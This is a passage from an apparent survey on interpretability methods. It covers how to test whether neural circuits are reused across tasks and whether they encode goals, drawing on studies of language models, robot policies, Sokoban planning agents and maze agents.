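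Much of this overlap could arise because the circuits favor the same type of part. One of the models, Gemma 2 2B, has 26 MLP blocks among its 234 parts, yet MLP blocks made up over 90% of its circuits. A circuit with 10% of the parts has about 23, of which perhaps 22 are MLP blocks. Two random sets of 23 parts would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.05. If each set had to include 22 MLP blocks, the two would share about 19 of them, for a similarity of 0.68. That is higher than the average Li and Subramani observed across all five models.

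A fair control is hard to build for large circuits. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the same size and mix of component types. If a circuit contains more than 13 of the 26 MLP blocks, too few blocks remain outside it to make a matching set.

Another worry is that disabling most of a model's MLP blocks may ruin every task, which would leave the specificity gap near zero whichever blocks the researcher chose. Li and Subramani partly addressed this by testing smaller sets of parts that belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's. Removing these sets generally hurt other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit they came from, except in the case of addition. Removing the parts exclusive to the addition circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

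The extraction method affected the circuits more than the task did. When Li and Subramani applied their two methods to the same task, the resulting circuits of heads and blocks had a Jaccard similarity of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between circuits for different tasks found with one method. Comparing a red circuit found with one method to a blue circuit found with another would therefore be a mistake.

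These models learned mainly by predicting text, so the figures may not carry over to reinforcement learning agents. But the same two measurements would work in a multi-task agent, with different grids as the examples for the key-fetcher.

### How the choice of unit changes the answer

A researcher can get almost any overlap by changing the size of the parts. Imagine a network with ten layers, 100 channels per layer and 100 weights per channel. Draw two random sets that each contain 1% of the weights, and count a channel or layer as part of a set if it contains at least one of the set's weights. The chance that a channel with $m$ weights counts is

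$$1-(1-p)^m=1-0.99^{100}\approx0.63$$

The same pair of sets then gives three very different results:

| Unit | Fraction of units in each set | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1% | 0.005 |
| Channel | 63% | 0.46 |
| Layer | 100% | 1 |

The network hasn't changed, and the two sets are unrelated. A report that two tasks "use the same layers" may therefore mean very little, and overlap between channels isn't comparable with overlap between weights unless each is given with its own chance level. Requiring a channel to contain several selected weights before it counts would reduce the overlap, but the result would then depend on the threshold.

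Small units have the opposite problem. The neuron circuits that Li and Subramani found for different tasks had almost no overlap, but this is weak evidence that the tasks work differently, because circuits also varied widely within a task. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. The damage from disabling the circuits is better evidence.

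Sparse autoencoder features, which are meant to correspond to meaningful concepts, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them. For a multi-task agent, it makes sense to start with the smallest unit that reliably recurs when the extraction is repeated on the same task, then check whether the conclusion holds with units one size larger and one size smaller.

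## Testing reuse by disabling and swapping components

An agent can use many of the same components for two tasks even if those components do a different job in each. To find out what a component does, a researcher has to disable it or change its activity and watch how the agent behaves. There are three main tests, and each can show something the previous one can't.

Suppose a researcher suspects that the key-fetching agent has one path-finding component for both keys, plus a "red selector" that matters only when the cue is red. The agent has also learned an unrelated task, pacing along a wall.

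The weakest test is to *disable the part that the tasks seem to share*. Without its path-finder, the agent should fail to fetch either key but still pace normally. Driscoll and colleagues ran this kind of test by disabling clusters of units in recurrent networks. A positive result shows that both fetching tasks need the part, but possibly for different reasons. The same units might find a path under the red cue and count the remaining steps under the blue one.

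A second test is to disable a part that seems to serve only one task. Without the red selector, the agent should fail to fetch the red key but still fetch the blue one. If so, not all damage to this network ruins every task, which makes the first result more convincing.

The strongest test is to copy the part's activity from one task into the other by activation patching. If the path-finder does the same job in both tasks, the rest of the network should be able to use activity copied from a red run into a blue one.

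The expected result depends on what the component does, so the researcher should write that result down before the test. Activity that represents "red key" should send the agent to the red key wherever it is in the new grid, but activity that represents a route should make the agent follow the old route, even if there is no key at the end.

The direction of copying matters too. According to *reward-lens* (2026), copying activity from a run without the behaviour into a run with it tests whether a component is necessary, and copying the other way tests whether it is sufficient. A common score for the second kind of test is

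$$R=\frac{M_{\text{patched}}-M_{\text{disabled}}}{M_{\text{intact}}-M_{\text{disabled}}}$$

where $M$ is a measure of performance. If the key-fetcher succeeds 95% of the time when intact, 15% with its path-finder disabled and 75% with activity copied in from the other task, then $R=0.60/0.80=0.75$.

### Reading the results

Most outcomes have more than one explanation:

| Intervention | Result | Likely meaning | Main alternative |
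|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the path-finder | Both keys fail, pacing survives | Both fetching tasks need it | It does a different job in each |
| Disable the path-finder | All three tasks fail | It is general machinery, such as movement | The intervention damaged the whole network |
| Disable the path-finder | Only the red key fails | It serves only the red task | The blue task has a backup |
| Disable the path-finder | Nothing fails | No task needs it | Every task has a backup |
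| Disable the red selector | Only the red key fails | It is specific to the red task | The replacement value happened to favour blue |
| Copy path-finder activity from red to blue | The agent follows the copied route | The activity does the same job in both tasks | The copy replaced nearly the whole computation |
| Copy path-finder activity from red to blue | The agent wanders or hits walls | The two tasks use the part differently | The copied activity clashed with the rest of the network |
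| Copy path-finder activity from red to blue | Nothing changes | The blue task doesn't use it | Other parts carry the same information |

Failed swaps are especially hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists three reasons why a patch can fail even if the researcher has found a relevant part: the copied value may be incompatible with its new context, several circuits may be redundant, or the behaviour may depend on activity spread over many components. It recommends checking whether patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it and both effects hold on new examples.

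*STAGE* (2026) reports a failed swap in OpenVLA, a robot policy. The researchers changed which object the instruction named, then copied one layer's activity from the new instruction's run into the original run. This patch moved the robot's action towards the correct action for the new object in only 37 of 100 examples. It changed the action by an average distance of 1.135, almost as much as changing the instruction did (1.290), but left it 1.344 away from the correct action, so the patch mostly pushed the robot in the wrong direction. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove the policy ignores the information in that layer.

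A useful control is to copy activity between two runs of the *same* task. If copying from one blue run to another also makes the key-fetcher hit walls, a failed copy from red to blue is not evidence about whether the two tasks share a component.

### Damage that looks like a result

Researchers often disable a unit by setting its activity to zero, which doesn't necessarily remove its information. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a scale that makes the problem visible. They take two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a matching false one, and record a unit's activity on each. If $a$ is its activity on the current input and $a'$ its activity on the partner, then setting the unit to $v$ gives a dose of

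$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a},\qquad m=\frac{a+a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, −1 gives it the partner's value, and 0 sets it midway between the two values, where it carries no information about the difference.

Suppose a unit in the key-fetcher has an activity of 6 under the red cue and 4 under the blue one, so the midpoint is 5. Setting the unit to zero during a red run gives a dose of $2(5-0)/(4-6)=-5$, which is five times as far from neutral as the ordinary blue value. The later layers therefore receive an exaggerated "blue" signal, and the agent will probably fail on the red task but may do well on the blue one. The researcher could then conclude that the unit serves only the red task, when it signals which key to fetch to the later layers under either cue. Setting the unit to the midpoint of 5 would be a fairer test.

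Disabling units can also make separate circuits look shared. If zeroing a group of units puts the later layers in a state that never occurred in training, the agent may fail both fetching tasks for reasons unrelated to path-finding. A good control is to disable other groups that do the same amount of damage overall. If this also ruins both fetching tasks and leaves pacing intact, the test gives no reason to single out the original group as a shared circuit.

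### Backups that hide a shared part

The opposite error occurs when a part matters but other parts compensate for its loss. The best-known case comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Anna and Tom went out; Tom gave a book to", it predicts "Anna", the name that appears only once. Three attention heads, called name movers, do much of the copying of that name to the output.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three heads lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

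To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measured how much removing each head matters before and after they removed the main heads, then ranked the heads by the increase. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, this method scored 0.94 at finding the eight known backups. The score fell to 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing rather than on damage in general.

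Backups could easily distort a comparison between tasks. Suppose the key-fetcher normally uses the same path-finder for red and blue keys, but has a backup that works only for blue ones. Disabling the main path-finder would make the agent fail only on the red task, so that path-finder would look specific to red. Searching for backups separately in each task would reveal the one for blue keys.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups lie dormant until something fails. They argue that the compensating parts are "counterweights", which push against the main signal all the time. In their account, a part's contribution to the answer is

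$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose applied to the main part and $\gamma$ is negative for a counterweight. Take a part with $\text{own}=0.5$ and $\gamma=-0.4$. In the intact network it contributes 0.1, so removing it alone does little harm. With the main signal neutralised, it contributes 0.5 and looks like a backup that has just switched on, though its wiring and its rule are unchanged.

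Under this account, removing both parts would also do more harm than the sum of the separate effects, so the extra damage that Gong and colleagues found can't distinguish the two explanations. Intermediate doses can distinguish them. At half strength, the counterweight contributes 0.3, while a backup that waits for a complete failure would still contribute 0.1. Across four language models, Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of 81 candidate parts responded reliably to the dose. They chose the candidates for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion may be different elsewhere. Straight lines fitted to three doses predicted the half doses well. In the name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

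### Injecting one task's activity into another

Grant and colleagues applied the swapping test to five robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. These policies learned mainly by imitating demonstrations, so the results are more useful for judging the test than for understanding agents trained on reward.

Their main subject, π0.5, combines a vision-language model that processes the images and the instruction with an 18-layer "action expert" that produces the next 50 movements. The researchers recorded the activity of two of the expert's layers while a simulated arm successfully did one task. They then gave π0.5 a different scene and instruction, and replaced those layers' activity with the recording at every step. This is called *injection*.

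To decide which task the arm was doing, they compared the direction of its action with the action from each task:

$$\Delta_t=\cos(a_t^{\text{injected}},a_t^{\text{source}})-\cos(a_t^{\text{injected}},a_t^{\text{instructed}})$$

They counted the source task as winning if $\Delta_t$ was above 0.05 and left out near-ties. The table also shows the results with ties included:

| Policy | Episodes | Followed the source task | With ties included | Completed the instructed task |
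|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The 6.7% for GR00T isn't strictly comparable, because it is based on the direction of the robot's hand instead of the commanded action. Even so, π0.5 is the only policy with a rate near 100% on both measures.

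The two low rates in the first column each average very different results. In SmolVLA, injecting the action expert made the arm follow the source task 78.6% of the time, while injecting the vision-language part did so 25.6% of the time and mostly made the arm stall. In GR00T, the rate ranged from 33.3% to 85.6% across three groups of tasks.

Random activity of the same size, injected into the same layers of π0.5, produced a source-task rate of 45.5% in 200 episodes, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the content of the recording matters. But "followed the source task" is a loose measure. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the recorded steps into a random order, π0.5 still counted as following the source task in 70% to 87% of episodes, although a shuffled movement can't trace the original path. A stricter comparison of whole paths favoured the source task in 87% of 338 episodes.

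They repeated the test on a real robot arm trained on 335 episodes in which people controlled it. One task was to put a soft toy in a bowl and the other was to stack a grey block on a blue one. With the block recording injected, the arm reached for the blocks in 26 of 26 trials, even though the instruction was about the toy. With the toy recording injected, it completed the toy task in 18 of 26 trials, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. In 49 trials without injection, the arm never did the source task.

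### A movement or an idea of the task?

The researchers also ran the displaced-object test mentioned earlier. The arm always went to the object's old position, closed its gripper there, and released at the position in the recording. If another block was in the old position, the arm picked up that one. When two blocks had changed places, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

The injected activity transferred a stored movement to fixed coordinates, not an idea of the task that the policy could apply to a new arrangement of objects. If the activity had represented "stack the grey block on the blue one", the rest of the policy could have located the grey block in the new scene.

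However, the test was almost certain to come out this way. The expert's layers are numbered from 0 to 17, and the recording replaced layers 16 and 17, so no later layer could compare the task with the scene. Grant and colleagues found that injecting these layers, along with the random noise from which π0.5 generates its movements, reproduced the source action exactly. They reused this noise on the real arm, so the experiment was close to replaying the arm's recorded commands.

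The injection results therefore show what the last layers contain, but π0.5 may still have a more general representation of the task in earlier layers. The results also don't show that the policy memorised the movement in training, since it may have computed the coordinates from the camera images when the researchers made the recording. Without injection, the real arm did reach for the displaced object. Better evidence of memorisation comes from a separate benchmark that Grant and colleagues cite, in which moving the objects cut π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%.

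A weaker injection lets the policy respond more to the scene. When the researchers blended the recording equally with the layers' normal activity, the simulated arm still followed the source task in 34 of 35 episodes. At a quarter strength, it did so in only four.

Editing the vision-language part had a very different effect. When Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words, π0.5 completed the chosen task in only 12 of 150 episodes. Adding a single direction to an early layer's activity raised that to 113 episodes. A random direction of the same size gave 6, and the edit for another task gave 2. Similar edits, in varying forms, worked in three of the other four policies. The researchers computed each edit from runs in the same scene, so the results show that early activity can select a task, but not that this would work in a new layout.

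*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* reports a test that does change the layout, in π0.5 and two other policies. Each scene contained two objects, such as an apple and a banana. The researchers varied the requested object and the objects' positions separately, which gives three kinds of donor run. Depending on what the copied activity represents, it should redirect the arm in some cases and not in others:

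| Copied activity represents | Different object, same target position | Different object, different target position | Same object, different target position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layout of the scene | Redirects | No effect | Redirects |
| Which object to pick up | Redirects | Redirects | No effect |
| Where to reach | No effect | Redirects | Redirects |

Activity from early layers at the object's name fitted the second row. For example, copying the activity for "banana" from a scene with the banana on the left could send the arm to a banana on the right. Activity from later layers fitted the third row, as did activity in the connection from the vision-language part to the action expert. Copying activity across a few layers of this connection moved π0.5's path more than 70% of the way to the other object when the target positions differed, but at most about 2% when they were the same.

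Information about which object to pick up therefore transfers between scenes, but only when taken from the earlier layers. By the time it reaches the action expert, it encodes a location. The study tested only the first moment of each episode, with objects in one of two positions, so its results may not apply to later stages such as grasping. The same three comparisons would suit the key-fetcher, with the two keys in place of the apple and banana.

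### Two language tasks with shared heads

Language models offer more detailed tests of reuse, although they learned mainly by predicting text. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared GPT-2 Medium's circuits for two tasks. One was the name task described above, and in the other the model had to name the colour of one of three coloured objects listed in the prompt. Of the 32 attention heads in at least one circuit, 25 (78%) were in both.

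The circuits follow similar steps. Some heads detect a repeated word, and "mover" heads copy the answer to the output. The main difference is in the heads that act between these two steps. In the name task, three "inhibition" heads steer the movers away from the repeated name, while in the colour task, three other heads steer them towards the right colour. When the researchers stopped the three colour-task heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to that of a random choice among the three colours. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads left accuracy at about 50%.

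The inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they attended to all the colours, including the right one, and slightly hurt performance. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend only to the wrong colours. They did the same with a fourth head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Together, these changes raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%.

The increase is less impressive than it looks because the researchers supplied the wrong answers for the heads to suppress. Intervening on the fourth head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, but this is little evidence of sharing, since that head acts directly on the output. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence. After the intervention, they attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the name circuit. The link from inhibition heads to mover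 heads apparently works in both tasks, even though the model doesn't use it effectively in the colour task.

### A circuit for counting down

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) started with one task and then looked for other tasks that use the same components. They asked the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a set length that ended in a given word. Three attention heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt, and their combined output grew as the end of the sentence approached.

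To test where the model stores the target length, the researchers copied activity from a prompt with a shorter target into one with a longer target. This made the model much more likely to produce the final word early. They then used prompts that stated no length and contained two random strings of equal length and the beginning of a third. When they replaced the activity at the ends of the first two strings with activity from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end sooner.

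The model also represents length in similar ways in the two settings, and the output of layer 18 shows a similar countdown near the ends of tweets, cryptographic hashes and table cells. Dunefsky and colleagues concluded from this that the model uses the same circuit in many tasks.

The swaps support a narrower claim because they moved a stored length between two prompts of the same kind, and they replaced all the activity at certain words rather than the output of the three heads. The evidence from tweets and tables comes from pattern matching, which can't show that the model relies on the heads in those cases. A direct test would be to disable the three heads and check whether every counting task fails. A stronger test would be to copy the stored length from a sentence prompt into a string prompt and see whether the string ends at the corresponding point.

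### Overlap without function, and function without overlap

Two circuits can overlap without having a common function, or have a common function with little overlap. One way to detect both cases is to run one task's circuit on another task, as *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) does. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) describes a version that keeps one task's circuit intact, replaces all other activity with activity from a corrupted input, and measures how well the model does a second task. Dividing the result by the score of the second task's own circuit makes results comparable. For example, if on the blue task the blue circuit preserves 80% of the key-fetcher's performance and the red circuit preserves 60%, the red circuit scores 0.75.

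*Circuit Compositions* (2024) found that circuits can overlap heavily without functioning alike. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting a sequence had Jaccard similarities of 0.36 to 0.42, while most pairs of circuits scored between 0.20 and 0.30. Yet these three did worse on one another's tasks than other circuits did. This can happen because circuits can share most of their parts and still differ in one that the task depends on. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) warns that the method rewards parts that help with the answer, so a circuit can score well partly because it leaves out parts that work against the answer.

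In Desai and Pendharkar's study of cyclic questions, by contrast, the circuits overlapped little but could partly repair one another when the shift matched. They disabled the donor task's neurons. For a question about months, for example, they set the weekday neurons to zero and then filled them with activity from a weekday question. The gap between matching and non-matching shifts averaged 0.65 over 42 ordered pairs of tasks (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.84).

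Most of that gap may come from harm done by the wrong donors. The researchers ran two other controls, one with donors from the opposite side of the cycle and one with random sets of neurons. The right donors beat the three controls by an average of 0.25. If all these averages cover the same cases, the right donors beat the other two controls by only about 0.05 on average, since $(3\times0.252-0.651)/2\approx0.05$. The copied activity clearly carries a shift that affects another task, but the evidence that it is especially good at repairing that task is much weaker.

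The low overlap is also open to doubt. The test included only examples in which disabling the weekday neurons hurt the answer about months, so in those cases the months task must have depended on some neurons that its own mask had left out. Only three of the seven masks preserved at least 80% of performance on newly worded questions. The masks may therefore have missed some ordinary reuse, making the tasks appear to share function without sharing neurons. Desai and Pendharkar cite an earlier study in which a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, used the same 28 neurons to do addition in several cyclic tasks.

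## Judging whether a shared circuit represents a goal

Suppose the path-finder passes the disabling and swapping tests, which show that the key-fetcher uses it for both keys. It may still not represent a goal, since a circuit that only detects walls could pass the same tests. To judge the goal claim, a researcher needs to work out what else the circuit could be, then find changes to the agent or its surroundings that would distinguish between these possibilities.

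### Four explanations

A *resettable goal* is the explanation that would support the claim that the circuit represents a goal. One part of the circuit holds a target, such as the position of a key, and planning machinery uses it to work out a route. The target can take many values, including places where the agent never received a reward.

The agent may instead have *separate reflexes* for each goal. A reflex links an observation to a move, such as "cue red, red key on the left, step left". The red and blue reflexes could share the weights that detect positions and drive the four moves, so they could easily be mistaken for one circuit.

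In a *cue-selected response*, the task cue switches the circuit between a few learned behaviours. If red keys were always in the left half of the grid during training, the red cue might select "search the left half" and the blue cue "search the right half". The circuit has only one setting per cue, so it cannot represent any other target.

Finally, the circuit may be *general machinery* for perception or navigation, which the agent would need whatever its goal. *EVOKE* (2026), which presents a method for training agents, separates what an action does from what it is worth. In simplified notation, the worth of action $a$ in state $s$ under goal $g$ is

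$$u_g(T(s,a))$$

where $T$ gives the result of the action and $u_g$ scores how useful that result is. Only $u_g$ changes with the goal. A capable agent has good reason to share $T$ across all its tasks, but finding $T$ reveals nothing about $u_g$.

One agent can contain all of these. The key-fetcher might have general wall detectors, a resettable target and a few reflexes for keys in the next square. Each of the four explanations therefore applies to a particular circuit rather than to the whole agent, and an agent may have a goal even if the circuit under study doesn't represent it.

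### What each explanation predicts

Psychologists face a similar problem with rats. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes a standard test in which a rat learns to run through a maze for food, and the experimenters then pair the food with an injection that makes the rat ill. They class the behaviour as goal-directed if the rat stops running to the food, and as a habit if it continues. *The syntax and semantics of goals* describes a variant in which the experimenters move the water in a maze, and suggests that combining goals with new knowledge is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

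These tests need some changes for a trained network. A rat learns that the food now makes it ill, but a network with frozen weights can't learn that a key has become worthless. The researcher can still move the key, rearrange the walls or edit the network's internal state. The four explanations predict different results for the key-fetcher:

| Change | Resettable goal | Separate reflexes | Cue-selected response | General machinery |
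|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the red key to an unfamiliar place | Goes to the new place | Goes there if a familiar reflex applies | Repeats the old response | Depends on other circuits |
| Put unfamiliar walls in the way | Finds a detour | Gets stuck where no reflex fits | Gets stuck or repeats the old route | Helps equally with either key |
| Copy the circuit's state from a blue run into a red run | Pursues the blue run's target by a sensible route | Repeats single moves from the blue run | Performs the blue response | Misjudges the layout but still pursues red |
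| Write in a target that has no cue | Goes to it | Keeps its old target | Keeps its old target | Keeps its old target |

The walls matter because a reflex can do very well on easy grids. Suppose the red key is two squares to the agent's right, and walls block every direction except left. The reflex "red key on the right, step right" keeps the agent walking into the wall, while a planner steps left, away from the key. But if training included many such dead ends, the agent could have learned reflexes for them too, so the arrangement has to be unfamiliar. A planner can also fail on an unfamiliar grid by planning badly, so failure is less informative than success.

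In the last row, the researcher has to write the target into the network's activity. A new cue wouldn't work because the agent couldn't interpret it, as with the held-out colours Laux and colleagues tested.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* suggests combining two goals as a further test. Its example is a rat with a big cheese straight ahead and a small cheese on either side. In one situation the rat wants the big cheese and the left one, and in another it wants the big cheese and the right one. Averaging the best route for each goal sends the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. Combining the goals before planning a route gets it all three. Similarly, if the key-fetcher's episodes continued after the first key, an agent that could combine targets should fetch both keys efficiently. Reflexes that took turns could also do this, so the keys should be laid out so that taking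 turns wastes many steps.

### Changing the target without planning

An agent can switch to a new target immediately and still not plan. One way is to store a *successor representation*, which records how much the agent can expect to visit each place from wherever it is now. If $T$ is the matrix of probabilities for moving between places under the agent's current policy, then, as *Reward Bases* explains, the stored matrix and the resulting values are

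$$M=I+\gamma T+\gamma^2T^2+\dots,\qquad V=Mr$$

where $r$ lists the reward at each place and $V$ lists how valuable it is to be there.

For example, suppose a left corridor leads to the red key and a right corridor to the blue key. Each key is one step from the first square of its corridor. With $\gamma=0.9$, the left square has an entry of 0.9 for red and 0 for blue, and the right square has the reverse. If only red earns a reward, the left square is worth 0.9 and the right one 0. Changing $r$ so that only blue earns a reward swaps these values without any new learning.

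Suppose the experimenter instead swaps which corridor each key is in. The stored matrix still links the right corridor to the blue key, so the agent goes right and finds the red one. It will keep making this mistake until it updates $M$.

This agent represents a goal by the definition used here, because $r$ records what the agent is pursuing, and when $r$ is changed the agent competently pursues the new target. But it has no planner. Editing the target therefore tests whether an agent has a resettable goal, and changing the routes tests whether it plans. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment that gave people both kinds of test by swapping either the rewards at the end of two sequences or the steps that led to them. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, behaviour based on a successor representation adapts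 to changes in an outcome's value but has difficulty with changes in the steps leading to it, and people show the same pattern.

The agents fit different columns of the table. Editing one channel often made the cheese-maze agent walk to an empty part of the maze, as expected if the channel holds a resettable goal. The Heist agent's map marked every place the agent still had to visit, so it could be general machinery. The Craftax agent seemed to have reflexes, and the last layers of the robot policy π0.5 held stored movements. The task-specific weights that Liu and colleagues found mostly lead out of the cue, which fits a cue-selected response, but a resettable goal would also need such weights.

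### What planning machinery looks like

The clearest examples of planning mechanisms come from agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Two teams have studied DRC networks, which learned the game by reinforcement learning without a built-in model of its rules. The network has three recurrent layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, which match the board square by square.

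Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions. For each square, they trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer. The probes did far better with the network's activity than with the raw board. In the Craftax agent, by contrast, the raw observation had predicted the next achievement as well as the network's activity did.

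The decoded plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, the agent began with an obvious route, found that it was blocked and switched to a longer one. It also changed its plans when walls appeared or disappeared, as expected of a planner (see the table). The researchers presented these cases as illustrations and did not report a success rate. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate during the wait.

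They then tried to rewrite the plans. They made 25 levels with a short route and a long one for the agent, and another 25 with two such routes for a box, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 of each kind. Normally the agent chose the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and an arrow at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route:

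| What the researchers added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, learned directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions did surprisingly well, and their results for the agent's route varied widely from one set to another, with standard deviations above 30 points. Evidently an edit doesn't always have to be meaningful to divert the agent from the short route. The box's route in layer 3 gives the cleanest comparison, 80.6% against 4.1% for random directions. The researchers also marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest, which is hard to explain if the edit simply replayed a stored movement.

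Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the plan can be read without probes. They identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as "path channels". Most of these stand for a direction, and high activity at a square means that a box or the agent will move that way from there. When the researchers erased the information these channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percentage points. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 points, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels' memory lowered it by 41.3, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

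By examining the weights between channels, Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the planning procedure:

1. The first layers detect boxes and targets and activate path channels in the squares next to them.
2. "Plan extension kernels", which are small grids of weights, spread this activity to the next square in the same direction. Weaker kernels spread it around corners.
3. Obstacles produce negative activity. The same kernels carry it back along the path, which erases the blocked part and lets another route develop.
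4. When two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides on this work, reports that removing the negative activity made the agent ignore a wall. It also reports that strengthening the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4 let the agent solve a 40×40 level, though it had trained only on 10×10 boards. Most of the analysis covers one network, but the researchers found the main parts in four others.

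### Does the Sokoban agent have a resettable goal?

There is strong evidence that these agents plan, but weaker evidence that they have a resettable goal, because the main interventions changed the agent's route or next move and not its destination. A better test would be to copy the activity that normally marks a target onto an empty square, then see whether the agent pushes a box there and leaves it.

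These agents also had only one kind of task, so the experiments couldn't test whether they reuse a planner across tasks. The same kernels handle every box and target, but much of that sharing is built in, because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every square. An agent that sometimes had to push boxes onto targets and sometimes into corners could test this. If its path channels and kernels served both tasks while different detectors marked the destinations, its layout would match the resettable-goal explanation.

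Taufeeque and colleagues call their network a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. They argue that activity in the path channels works partly like a value function but differs from the training reward. The agent lost 0.1 reward for each step, so activity that tracked the reward should be weaker for longer paths, but they found no such effect.

The agent still tends to take shorter paths because it finishes planning them sooner. Suppose the plan grows by two squares from each end every time the network runs through its layers. A path of 8 squares joins up after two runs and a path of 16 after four. By then, the shorter path has already suppressed the longer one. The researchers used this timing effect to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

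Whether this makes the network an optimiser depends partly on the definition. The slides define optimisation as considering many plans and choosing the best by some criterion, which a race between paths meets only loosely. The network reliably favours short paths, but no number in it represents that preference. This matters more than the definition when searching for goals, because a probe for "path length is bad" could find nothing even though the agent keeps choosing short paths.

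### Preferences as a behavioural check

An agent's choices can also provide evidence about its goals, without access to its network. Brown and Young trained agents in 8×8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one goal each. Another 96 learned one goal and then another, with 3 million training steps for each.

They then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, using 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. Most of these pairs were unlike anything in training, and some objects had colours or shapes that the agents had never seen. To test whether an agent's choices were coherent, Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ and assumed that

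$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\sigma(s_A-s_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

They estimated each agent's scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This accuracy is impressive because the agents had trained with only one object in the maze and nothing required them to rank objects consistently.

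Earlier goals also persisted. An agent that had learned to reach red crosses and then black diamonds still valued red things and crosses. Keeping the old preference never reduced the reward of these 108 agents, because their second-stage mazes contained only the new goal.

### Ten numbers that predict a preference

Brown and Young also built a model, called *latent policy gradients*, that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It describes the agent with just ten numbers, one for each of four colours and six shapes, although the real network has 4.8 million parameters. If $\phi$ is a list with a 1 for each feature an object has and 0 elsewhere, the object's value is

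$$v=\phi\cdot Sw$$

where $w$ holds the ten numbers. The matrix $S$ makes some features easier to learn than others, and lets training on one feature affect another. Training on a goal adjusts $w$ until the goal's value reaches a fixed level, $1/\tau$. If training continues for long enough, the result is approximately

$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^\top\phi\rVert^2}\,S^\top\phi$$

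A small example shows what this means. Let $1/\tau=2$, start all the numbers at zero, and let every feature learn equally fast without affecting the others. Training on a red cross has to raise its value from 0 to 2, so "red" and "cross" each rise to 1. Now train the agent on a red diamond. Its value is already 1 because it is red, so it needs only 1 more, which "red" and "diamond" share equally:

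| Feature | After red cross | After red diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cross | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.5 |

The example reproduces three patterns that Brown and Young saw in the real agents. The value of "cross" persists, the repeated feature "red" becomes stronger, and "diamond" gains less than the 1 it would have gained if "red" had started at zero. The red cross is now worth 2.5 and the red diamond 2, so this simplified agent would choose the old goal over the new one about 62% of the time.

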